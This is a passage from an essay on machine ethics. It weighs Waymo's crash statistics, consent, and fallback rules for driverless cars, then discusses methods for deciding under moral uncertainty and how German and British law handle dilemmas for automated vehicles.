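That answers the objection as an argument for a ban, because a ban does not produce any of the other measures. A government that could lower the speed limit but hasn't cannot treat those people as already saved. But the other measures, if adopted, would reduce the benefit of driverless cars. According to the RAC Foundation, the British government wants to cut road deaths and serious injuries by 65 per cent by 2035, and its proposals include a minimum learning period for new drivers and eye tests for drivers over 70. If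 human drivers in Waymo's cities cut their injury crashes by the same percentage, their rate would fall from 3.77 to 1.32 crashes per million miles. If Waymo's rate stayed at 0.67, its advantage would shrink from 3.10 to 0.65, a drop of about four-fifths.

Waymo's rate would probably fall as well, since other drivers cause many of its crashes. Almost half of its injury crashes are front-to-rear collisions. According to Smart Cities Dive, IIHS found that Waymo's cars hit the vehicle ahead 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, but other vehicles hit them from behind only 40 per cent less often. Drivers who could see properly and kept their distance would run into Waymo's cars less often.

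### Winners, losers and consent

A fall in the total number of injuries could still leave people on foot in more danger. On Waymo's figures this has not happened:

| Injury crashes involving | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 93 | 7 |
| Cyclists | 65 | 9 |
| Motorcyclists | 43 | 8 |
| Front-to-rear collisions | 169 | 88 |

The improvement is smallest for people in front-to-rear collisions, but even there the number of crashes fell by almost half.

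A smaller group could still be worse off without anyone noticing. Suppose one pedestrian in a hundred uses a wheelchair and the software is bad at recognising wheelchairs. Human drivers would have injured about one wheelchair user over the whole distance. If Waymo's cars had injured three, the total for pedestrians would still look excellent, and nobody could be sure the three injuries weren't just bad luck. Testing the software on wheelchairs before release would reveal the problem much sooner than crash statistics would.

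Group statistics also cannot settle an individual's complaint. Software makes different mistakes from human drivers, so a driverless car will sometimes hit a person whom no human driver would have hit. She never agreed to that risk, and it is no comfort to her that several hundred strangers are unhurt. One reply is that those strangers did not agree to a ban either. Nobody can know in advance who will be in either group, and until the crashes happen, each resident is probably safer with the cars. Pedestrians have never consented to human drivers either, and a rule that required everyone's consent would forbid all traffic.

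This reply works only if people are safer from the start. Kalra and Groves's model also allows a harsher policy, in which a government releases cars that are worse than human drivers because they will learn faster on the road. If they learned fast enough, the total number of deaths by 2070 might be lower. But the people who died in the first years would have died for the benefit of people decades later, without having been made safer themselves, so the objection about consent seems decisive here. Kalra and Groves assumed that the cars would be at least slightly better than human drivers on the day of release. The German ethics commission would rule out the harsher policy, since it would license the cars only if they cause less harm than people do.

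Consent also supports more modest demands than a ban. Residents can reasonably expect an elected body to decide whether to allow the cars, and the company to compensate anyone its cars injure, without a long fight over fault. With both in place, the cars would still save nearly as many lives.

### The company's own figures

Nearly everything known about the safety of driverless cars comes from Waymo, which sells rides in them. The company reports its own crashes, measures its own mileage, and chooses how to estimate the crash rate of human drivers. Hawkins notes in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that some safety advocates call its data incomplete.

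The crash reports are the least worrying part of the evidence. American law requires them, and the regulator can act against a company that leaves some out. Waymo also publishes a list of every crash it counted, so others can repeat the analysis. The mileage figure is less reliable, because companies don't have to disclose it, and even IIHS had to use the total Waymo supplied. Still, human drivers would have 182 injury crashes in about 48 million miles, so Waymo's cars would be no safer than people only if the company had overstated its mileage more than fivefold.

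A more serious limitation is that the record covers only one company. IIHS also found 50 crashes involving Cruise and ten involving Zoox that a driver would normally report, but it could not work out how safe those cars were because neither company had disclosed its miles. Waymo's results are therefore not evidence that a competitor's cars are safe. They support letting Waymo operate on the kinds of street where its cars have a record, and requiring other companies to publish their mileage before they ask for the same permission. IIHS's president, David Harkey, said that these cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but that the federal reporting system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

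Some people will want more than that before they allow the cars. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, Jonathan Adkins, who heads the association of American state highway-safety offices, complains that people have expected driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the number of deaths that human drivers cause. There can be a good reason to hold a company to a higher standard than a private driver, since one fault in its software affects the whole fleet. But if driverless cars are kept off the road until they are perfect, the driving in the meantime is left to humans, who fall far short of that standard.

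### A narrow bar and a broad one

None of this helps to decide what a car should do at the bend. Two companies could run identical cars, except that one company's cars steer onto the pavement to save the greater number and the other's stay in their lane. If that choice arose once in a billion miles, probably neither fleet would have met it in 271 million, and their crash records would look the same. A ministry that studied those records could have excellent grounds for licensing both companies without knowing which was right about the bend. This is roughly the position Susan Anderson had reached by 2021, when she accepted driverless cars because they do less harm but left the dilemmas to a vote.

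The same figures can be used to compare what is lost under two kinds of bar. A broad bar keeps driverless cars off the road, while a narrow one lets them drive but requires a fallback action, such as braking in the lane, in a disputed emergency.

On Waymo's figures, the broad bar would have led to 841 more injury crashes over the distance driven so far, or one every 320,000 miles. The narrow bar adds harm only when the fallback does more harm than the car's own choice would have. To do as much harm as the broad bar, the fallback would have to cause an extra injury crash every 320,000 miles, but Waymo's cars have an injury crash of any kind only about once every 1.5 million miles. Even on the most pessimistic estimate above, of 170 crashes avoided, the fallback would have to cause an extra injury crash every 1.6 million miles, which is nearly as often as the cars now have one for any reason.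 Emergencies that divide ethicists are surely much rarer than that.

Someone who thinks causing an injury is worse than allowing one could give Waymo's crashes extra weight, but at these rates a ban would come out ahead only if each Waymo crash counted more than 5.6 times as much as a crash by a human driver. That threshold is generous to the ban because it attributes to Waymo every crash its cars were in, including those where another driver hit them.

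The narrow bar does little harm only if the fallback works. In San Francisco, the dragging of a woman and the blackout showed two ways it may fail. Waymo's figures miss some of the harm a poor fallback can do. They include crashes in which somebody hits a stopped Waymo car, but not those in which a driver swerves around one and hits somebody else, because police records do not list a vehicle that nobody touched. They also leave out delays to fire engines blocked by driverless cars.

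False alarms could do the most harm. A car required to brake hard in a disputed emergency must first detect the emergency, and if its software mistakenly detects one, the car will brake hard in ordinary traffic with other cars close behind. Front-to-rear collisions are already the most common way for people to get hurt in a crash with a Waymo. A legislature that wanted the narrow bar would therefore have to specify when the fallback applies, and should probably reserve it for cases in which the car cannot avoid hitting someone.

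## Can a machine act rightly before the disagreement is settled?

When a car brakes and stays in its lane in an emergency where people disagree about what it should do, it does so because somebody chose that fallback. Engineers therefore need a way to choose while ethicists still disagree. They could look for a rule that people on each side can accept, leave the choice to the law, or have the machine weigh several moral theories against each other.

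### Weighing rival theories

People often act sensibly without knowing all the facts. Someone who thinks a mushroom is probably edible may still leave it on the plate, because being poisoned is much worse than going hungry. In 2017 Kyle Bogosian proposed that machines handle uncertainty about which moral view is correct in much the same way. Pamela Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, quotes his advice to "design machines to be fundamentally uncertain about morality". Such a machine would give some weight to each theory that might be correct. Vikram Bhargava and Tae Wan Kim also argued in 2017 for taking this approach with driverless cars.

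The machine needs two sets of numbers. A credence is the probability that a theory is correct, and the credences in all the theories add up to one. A choiceworthiness score measures how good an option is according to one theory. The most popular rule, which MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, examine at length, is to choose the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness. With two theories, that is:

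V(a) = C₁ × W₁(a) + C₂ × W₂(a)

Here a is an option, C₁ and C₂ are the credences in the two theories, and W₁(a) and W₂(a) are the option's scores.

Suppose the designers of the car at the bend have a credence of 0.6 in a theory that counts deaths and 0.4 in a theory that forbids sacrificing a bystander. The scores are invented:

| Option | Counts deaths (0.6) | Protects the bystander (0.4) | Expected value |
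|---|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Brake and stay in lane | 4 | 6 | 4.8 |
| Hand over to the passenger | 2 | 3 | 2.4 |

Braking wins, even though swerving scores best on the theory that counts deaths, which the designers think more likely. Braking is six points worse than swerving if that theory is correct, but 16 points better if the other is. Swerving would win only if the designers were more than about 73 per cent confident in the theory that counts deaths.

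Handing control to the passenger scores lower than braking on both theories, because the passenger has no time to respond, so no change in the credences can make it the best option. The ethicists' disagreement about whether to swerve or brake is no reason for the car to hand over control, which they both think is worse than braking.

Disagreement can be a reason to hold back in other situations. Suppose a woman with dementia asks her care robot when her dead husband will be home. Telling her the truth scores 8 on a theory that condemns lying and −6 on a theory that puts her comfort first. A comforting lie scores −6 and 8 respectively, and fetching the nurse scores 5 on both. Designers who were certain of either theory would have the robot answer her, but if their credence in each is between about 21 and 79 per cent, fetching the nurse has the highest expected value, because it scores nearly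 as high on each theory as that theory's best option. Defenders of the bar could use this condition to test when a machine should hold back.

The method resembles Matheson's principle of moral caution, but it covers more cases. Robinson's example is a couple who disagree about whether they must give their holiday money to charity. Keeping the money would be very bad if they have that duty, while giving it away would be only mildly bad if they don't. A machine advising them might therefore tell them to give, even if its credence in the duty is 0.5. Moral caution probably supports giving too, but it applies only when somebody knows that one option is permissible. Expected choiceworthiness can also compare options when all of them may be seriously wrong, as they may be at the bend.

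The designers still need a source for the credences. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, suggest using the designer's own beliefs or a survey of the people affected. *Computer Says I Don’t Know* (2021) offers a way to simplify such a survey by grouping a society's members into a few classes with distinct moral preferences. But the share of people who accept a theory is not the probability that it is correct. A survey taken when most people accepted slavery would have given the machine a fairly high credence that slavery was permissible.

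### Theories without a common scale

The table assumes that a point on one theory is worth the same as a point on the other. If the designers doubled all the scores on the theory that counts deaths, that theory would still rank the three options in the same order. But the expected values would become 8 for swerving, 7.2 for braking and 3.6 for handing over, and the car would swerve. Ecoffet and Lehman doubt that anyone can put theories as different as utilitarianism and deontology on a common scale.

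They therefore tested methods in which a theory's influence depends on its credence, not on the size of the numbers it assigns. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, and treated each theory as a voter with its own rewards.

One method, Nash voting, gives every theory the same number of votes to distribute over a series of decisions. A program using this method multiplies each theory's votes by its credence and takes the option with the highest total. Ecoffet and Lehman tried this in a simple grid world where a trolley is heading for several people. The program can do nothing, divert the trolley towards two other people, or stop it by pushing a large man in front of it. Pushing him does the least harm, so it scores best on utilitarianism. Their version of deontology counts only harm that the program itself causes,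 so doing nothing scores zero, diverting scores −1 and pushing scores −4.

Nash voting almost never diverted the trolley, even though that looks like a fair compromise, because the theory with slightly more credence could win by putting its whole budget on its preferred option. In the classic trolley problem, the number of people in danger made no difference to the result unless there was a reason to save some votes for an expected second decision.

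Variance voting leaves no room for such tactics. It rescales each theory's scores so that they are equally spread out, multiplies them by the credence in each theory, and adds them up. This method did choose the compromise when the credences were close, and it diverted the trolley more readily as the number of people in danger rose. Ecoffet and Lehman then added the option of setting off a disaster that would harm a great many people. The program never chose it, since it was the worst option on both theories. But in many cases where the program had previously diverted the trolley, it now did nothing, because more of utilitarianism's influence went toward opposing the disaster.

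The same thing can happen at the bend. If this is the only decision the car ever faces, the invented scores give these results:

| Method | Swerve | Brake | Hand over | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected choiceworthiness | 2 | 4.8 | 2.4 | Brake |
| The same, with the scores for counting deaths doubled | 8 | 7.2 | 3.6 | Swerve |
| Variance voting | 0.27 | 0.13 | −0.40 | Swerve |
| Variance voting, with accelerating as a fourth option | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.48 | Brake |

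Accelerating towards the two people scores −20 on both theories. Nobody would choose it, but listing it as an option changes the car's choice from swerving to braking.

Better programming cannot remove every oddity of this kind. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, unless a single voter dictates the result, no voting method that leaves nothing to chance can meet two reasonable conditions: it never chooses an option if every voter prefers some other one, and adding an option never makes it switch between two that were already there. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest that the best method may depend on the theories and the field in which the machine works, but whoever picks the method may be deciding whether the car swerves.

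Braking scores higher than handing over in every row of the table. Expected choiceworthiness and variance voting both rank one option above another whenever it scores higher on every theory. A designer can therefore use either method to rule out options that are worse on every theory, without settling how the theories compare. The methods are much less useful for choosing between swerving and braking.

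### When credences depend on the situation

Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, challenge even the guarantee that a machine will never prefer an option that is worse on every theory. They argue that the credence in a theory should depend on the circumstances and the option under consideration. In their example, a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital can save either an unconscious patient or a store of insulin. The country is under blockade. If the blockade continues, the insulin could treat dozens of people, but the robot lacks the time and computing power to predict whether it will. Szabo and Modgil would therefore lower the credence in utilitarianism for saving the insulin, but not for saving the patient. They argue that the robot should then save the patient, even if most people favour utilitarianism.

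If credences vary in this way, a machine may choose an option that is worse on both theories. Suppose braking scores 4 on the first theory and 6 on the second, while handing over scores 3 and 5. If the credence in the first theory is 0.9 for braking but 0.1 for handing over, braking gets 4.2 and handing over gets 4.8. Szabo and Modgil see this as a variant of Simpson's paradox, in which a hospital can have better survival rates than its rival for both mild and severe cases, yet a worse rate overall, because it treats more of the severe ones.

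A consequentialist could object that an unreliable forecast is a reason to change the score for saving the insulin, not to doubt utilitarianism. If the robot can't tell whether the blockade will last, the insulin can be expected to save fewer lives, and utilitarianism already takes that into account. In any case, varying the credences could not justify handing over at the bend, because with the original scores, braking gets at least 4 and handing over gets at most 3, whatever the credences are.

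Szabo and Modgil are more persuasive about where credences come from. Surveys usually use simplified scenes like the trolley problem, where the outcome of each choice is known. Someone who favours deciding by the number of deaths in such a scene may not want a car to do so when its sensors can barely detect how many people are in the road.

### A disputed method for disputed questions

Philosophers also disagree about whether people should treat moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts. Andrew Sepielli (2018) discusses the worry that doing so leads to an endless regress, because someone who doesn't know what to do may also not know how to act on that uncertainty, and so on. Robinson describes a similar difficulty with disagreement. People who disagree about whether seat belts should be compulsory may also disagree about whether to vote on the question or weigh the arguments, and then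 about how to settle that. In her view, a designer has to start somewhere, without complete agreement or certainty.

An engineer who programs a car to maximise expected choiceworthiness has taken a side in a philosophical dispute on behalf of everyone the car might hit. This is not a reason to bar autonomous machines from acting under moral disagreement, because ethicists dispute that bar as well.

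Some methods nearly reverse the bar. *Expected Moral Shortfall for Ethical Competence in Decision-making Models* (2026) proposes hard moral constraints for machines in fields like medicine, where ethical guidelines are well established, and softer ones where people have agreed on fewer guidelines. Hard constraints would need a firm basis, but softer ones would also give a machine more freedom where people are least sure how it should behave, which is what the Andersons wanted to prevent.

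### Looking for the truth or for a compromise

All these methods treat disagreement as a sign that nobody knows the right answer. But it can also be a practical conflict between people who have to share the same roads. In an earlier paper with the same title, Robinson distinguished epistemic solutions, which aim at moral truth, from political solutions, which aim at a fair compromise.

She explains the difference with two simpler disagreements. Alice thinks the cinema is open and Bob thinks it is closed. One of them is right, and what each believes is evidence about the facts. Carla wants to go skiing and Dan wants to go snorkelling. Neither holiday is correct, so they need an arrangement that both can accept. If there are moral facts, a moral disagreement has a right answer, like the one about the cinema, but a fair compromise may still be the right way to deal with it.

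Engineers could use the same survey about the bend to look for the truth or to find a compromise. Suppose 60 per cent of people want the car to swerve. An engineer looking for the truth would ask how reliable their judgement is, and might give more weight to people who have studied the question. One looking for a compromise would ask what the other 40 per cent could accept. Both sides might agree, for example, that cars should take blind bends more slowly, which would make the choice rarer. Slowing down would probably do more good than finding out who was right about swerving.

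In the 2023 paper, Robinson calls political solutions "compromise solutions" and adds a third kind, moral solutions, which apply a moral theory or a shared principle largely without regard to who disagrees about what. She considers these the weakest. Picking one theory is risky because it may be wrong, and neither a shared principle nor GenEth can settle the questions on which people still disagree.

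She thinks neither of the other two kinds is always better. People might accept a machine that weighed everybody's moral views as evidence just as readily as one that sought a compromise. She proposes choosing by moral risk, meaning the chance of doing wrong and how bad the wrong would be. An option that every plausible theory permits carries very little moral risk. The risk also depends on the quality of the machine's information. A machine that worked out a compromise on healthcare from people's Amazon purchases might be much riskier than one that consulted moral philosophers.

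Robinson says that never letting machines decide where people disagree would give up most of the potential benefits of artificial intelligence. But she sets aside when people should use them, and accepts that keeping them away from especially sensitive decisions, such as when to launch nuclear missiles, is one way to reduce moral risk. Her approach therefore allows for barring machines from some decisions, as long as those who defend the bar also consider the risk of not letting machines act.

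### Asking the public for a principle

In 2020 the Andersons themselves, with Edmond Awad and the computer scientist Beishui Liao, proposed a compromise that combines ethical principles with public opinion. Members of the public judge short descriptions of cases in which values conflict, and a program extracts a principle from their answers, much as GenEth does with the answers of ethicists. In their 2021 interview, Anderson and colleagues discuss the proposal as a way to let citizens help choose a machine's principles. A written principle has an advantage over a count of votes because people can read it, notice a consequence they dislike, and object before any machine acts on it.

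However, majority opinion does not always add up to a principle. Take the old man who wants a fourth glass of wine. His robot can pour it, refuse, or phone his doctor. Suppose the public splits into three equal groups:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Pour | Refuse | Phone |
| Group 2 | Refuse | Phone | Pour |
| Group 3 | Phone | Pour | Refuse |

Two thirds of the public prefer pouring to refusing, two thirds prefer refusing to phoning, and two thirds prefer phoning to pouring. Each group's views are consistent, yet whatever the robot does, most people would rather it did something else. If the designers hold a vote between two options and then between the winner and the third, the order of the votes determines what the robot does.

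Baum and Slavkovik (2025) argue in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that designers who combine people's moral preferences still make moral choices themselves when they decide whose preferences count, how to measure them and how to combine them. If they train a system on human feedback, these choices may end up in the finished model, where nobody can easily inspect them.

Their example is a program that decides whether to remove a post with the famous wartime photograph of a naked girl after a napalm attack. Its designers first have to decide which features matter, such as the girl's nakedness, the photograph's historical importance and the fact that she is still alive. Then they have to decide how much each matters. Even if leaving the post up scores 4 and removing it scores 3, they still need a rule for which scores are good enough to make an option permissible.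 The public could vote on any of these questions, but somebody has to choose which ones.

This criticism refutes the view that a survey makes a machine morally neutral. It is weaker against Susan Anderson's proposal, because she openly wants people to choose a rule so that they will accept the cars. Moving a moral choice from a software team to other people can also be an improvement, if those people are entitled to make it and know they are making it.

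### What German law requires

Parliaments have a better claim to make such choices than the organisers of an online survey. In 2017 Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving left some dilemmas open but held that introducing automated cars might be ethically required. Traffic Technology Today reported that the German cabinet then adopted an action plan to implement the commission's results. At a Bundestag (2021) hearing on an autonomous driving bill, one speaker suggested that all the parties wanted to use the technology and that the question was how to do so.

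The bill became law in July 2021. Under section 1e of Germany's Road Traffic Act, an autonomous car needs an accident-avoidance system that does three things:

- It works to avoid and reduce harm.
- If the car cannot avoid harming one protected interest or another, it considers how important each is, and gives human life the highest priority.
- If the car cannot avoid endangering one human life or another, it does not weigh them further by personal characteristics.

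German law settles some dilemmas clearly. A car must hit a parked motorbike rather than a pedestrian, and it may not spare a child over the man beside her because she is younger. The German parliament went against the preference of most Moral Machine players when it ruled out choosing by age, whereas Susan Anderson would have had it adopt the majority's view.

The law is much less clear about the bend. The duty to reduce harm may favour swerving, since one death is less harm than two. But the section does not state whether a vehicle may choose between human lives by number, and it does not repeat the commission's rule against sacrificing people not involved in creating the risk. A manufacturer could find some support in it for either answer.

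The law is more specific about holding back. If a car could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it has to stop in the safest place it can reach and switch on its hazard lights. It then suggests a manoeuvre to a human supervisor, who decides whether to approve it. This suits a car stuck behind a broken-down lorry where the road markings forbid overtaking, because the supervisor has time to look at the situation, but it does not help the car at the bend.

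In Germany, the Federal Motor Transport Authority grants the operating permits for autonomous cars, according to a Bundestag document. Kleemann and Arzt (2021), in *Das Gesetz zum „autonomen“ Fahren in Deutschland*, observe that the law places responsibility mainly on the vehicle's keeper rather than on a driver, and that a private person could hardly fulfil the keeper's duties. The industry association Bitkom, in *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), wants changes that would make private self-driving cars realistic. Another Bundestag document describes the national rules as an interim framework until European law is harmonised. Parliament can therefore allow the cars now and still revise the rules, whereas under the Andersons' bar the cars would have to wait for ethicists to agree.

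### What British law leaves to ministers

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 contains no comparable rule for dilemmas. It requires the transport secretary to prepare a statement of safety principles after consulting business, road-user and road-safety groups. The principles must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that they make British roads safer.

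The second aim concerns road traffic as a whole, and a minister can pursue it without knowing what a car should do at the bend. The careful and competent driver is a higher standard than the average driver, but that standard doesn't settle the dilemma either. One such driver might swerve and another might stay in her lane, without either lacking care or skill.

The British government asked for evidence on the principles in June 2025. At the time, it planned to have the whole Act in force in the second half of 2027. Ministers could use the principles to set a rule for dilemmas, but the Act doesn't require them to. If they don't, the choice will remain with manufacturers, unless the authorities that approve the cars insist on an answer.

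### Can a lawful decision replace consensus?

A law changes what a manufacturer has to justify, even if ethicists still disagree. The case for the bar depends on the assumption that a machine acting on a disputed question would be acting on a principle nobody could justify. If a parliament has chosen the rule, the manufacturer can justify following it without claiming that it is morally correct. Judges do something similar when the law requires them to pass a sentence they consider too lenient. Robinson cites the legal philosopher Larry Alexander's view that communities need an authoritative way to settle moral disagreements because it helps people cooperate, reduces errors and makes decisions easier.

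The objection that one disputed opinion would govern every car also becomes much weaker. Every traffic law imposes one answer on everybody, including people who voted against it, and most people accept this if they had a fair say and can try to change the law later.

A fair vote is not enough to make a rule acceptable. A parliament could order cars to spare citizens before foreigners, and an engineer would be right to refuse to program that. Lawful authority therefore needs limits, such as Germany's ban on weighing lives by personal characteristics. People dispute these limits too. Someone who would save a child before a man of 90, for example, would think the German ban is a mistake. Limits should protect everyone from the majority's worst decisions, but it is unreasonable to demand that nobody dispute them.

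A law can replace consensus only on questions that it answers. If German law permits either choice at the bend, each manufacturer has to choose, and no voter has approved the result. A regulator could partly correct this by refusing a permit until the manufacturer publishes its rule for these emergencies. Parliament could then overturn any rule it disliked. In the meantime, it could require every car to brake and stay in its lane.

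Lawful authority is also weaker over people who have no part in making the law. A pedestrian in Munich can usually vote for or against the politicians who write Germany's traffic rules, but civilians in a country under attack have no say in the rules the attacking army gives its autonomous weapons. Approval by the attacker's parliament, even after a long and fair debate, would not give those civilians any reason to accept the rules.
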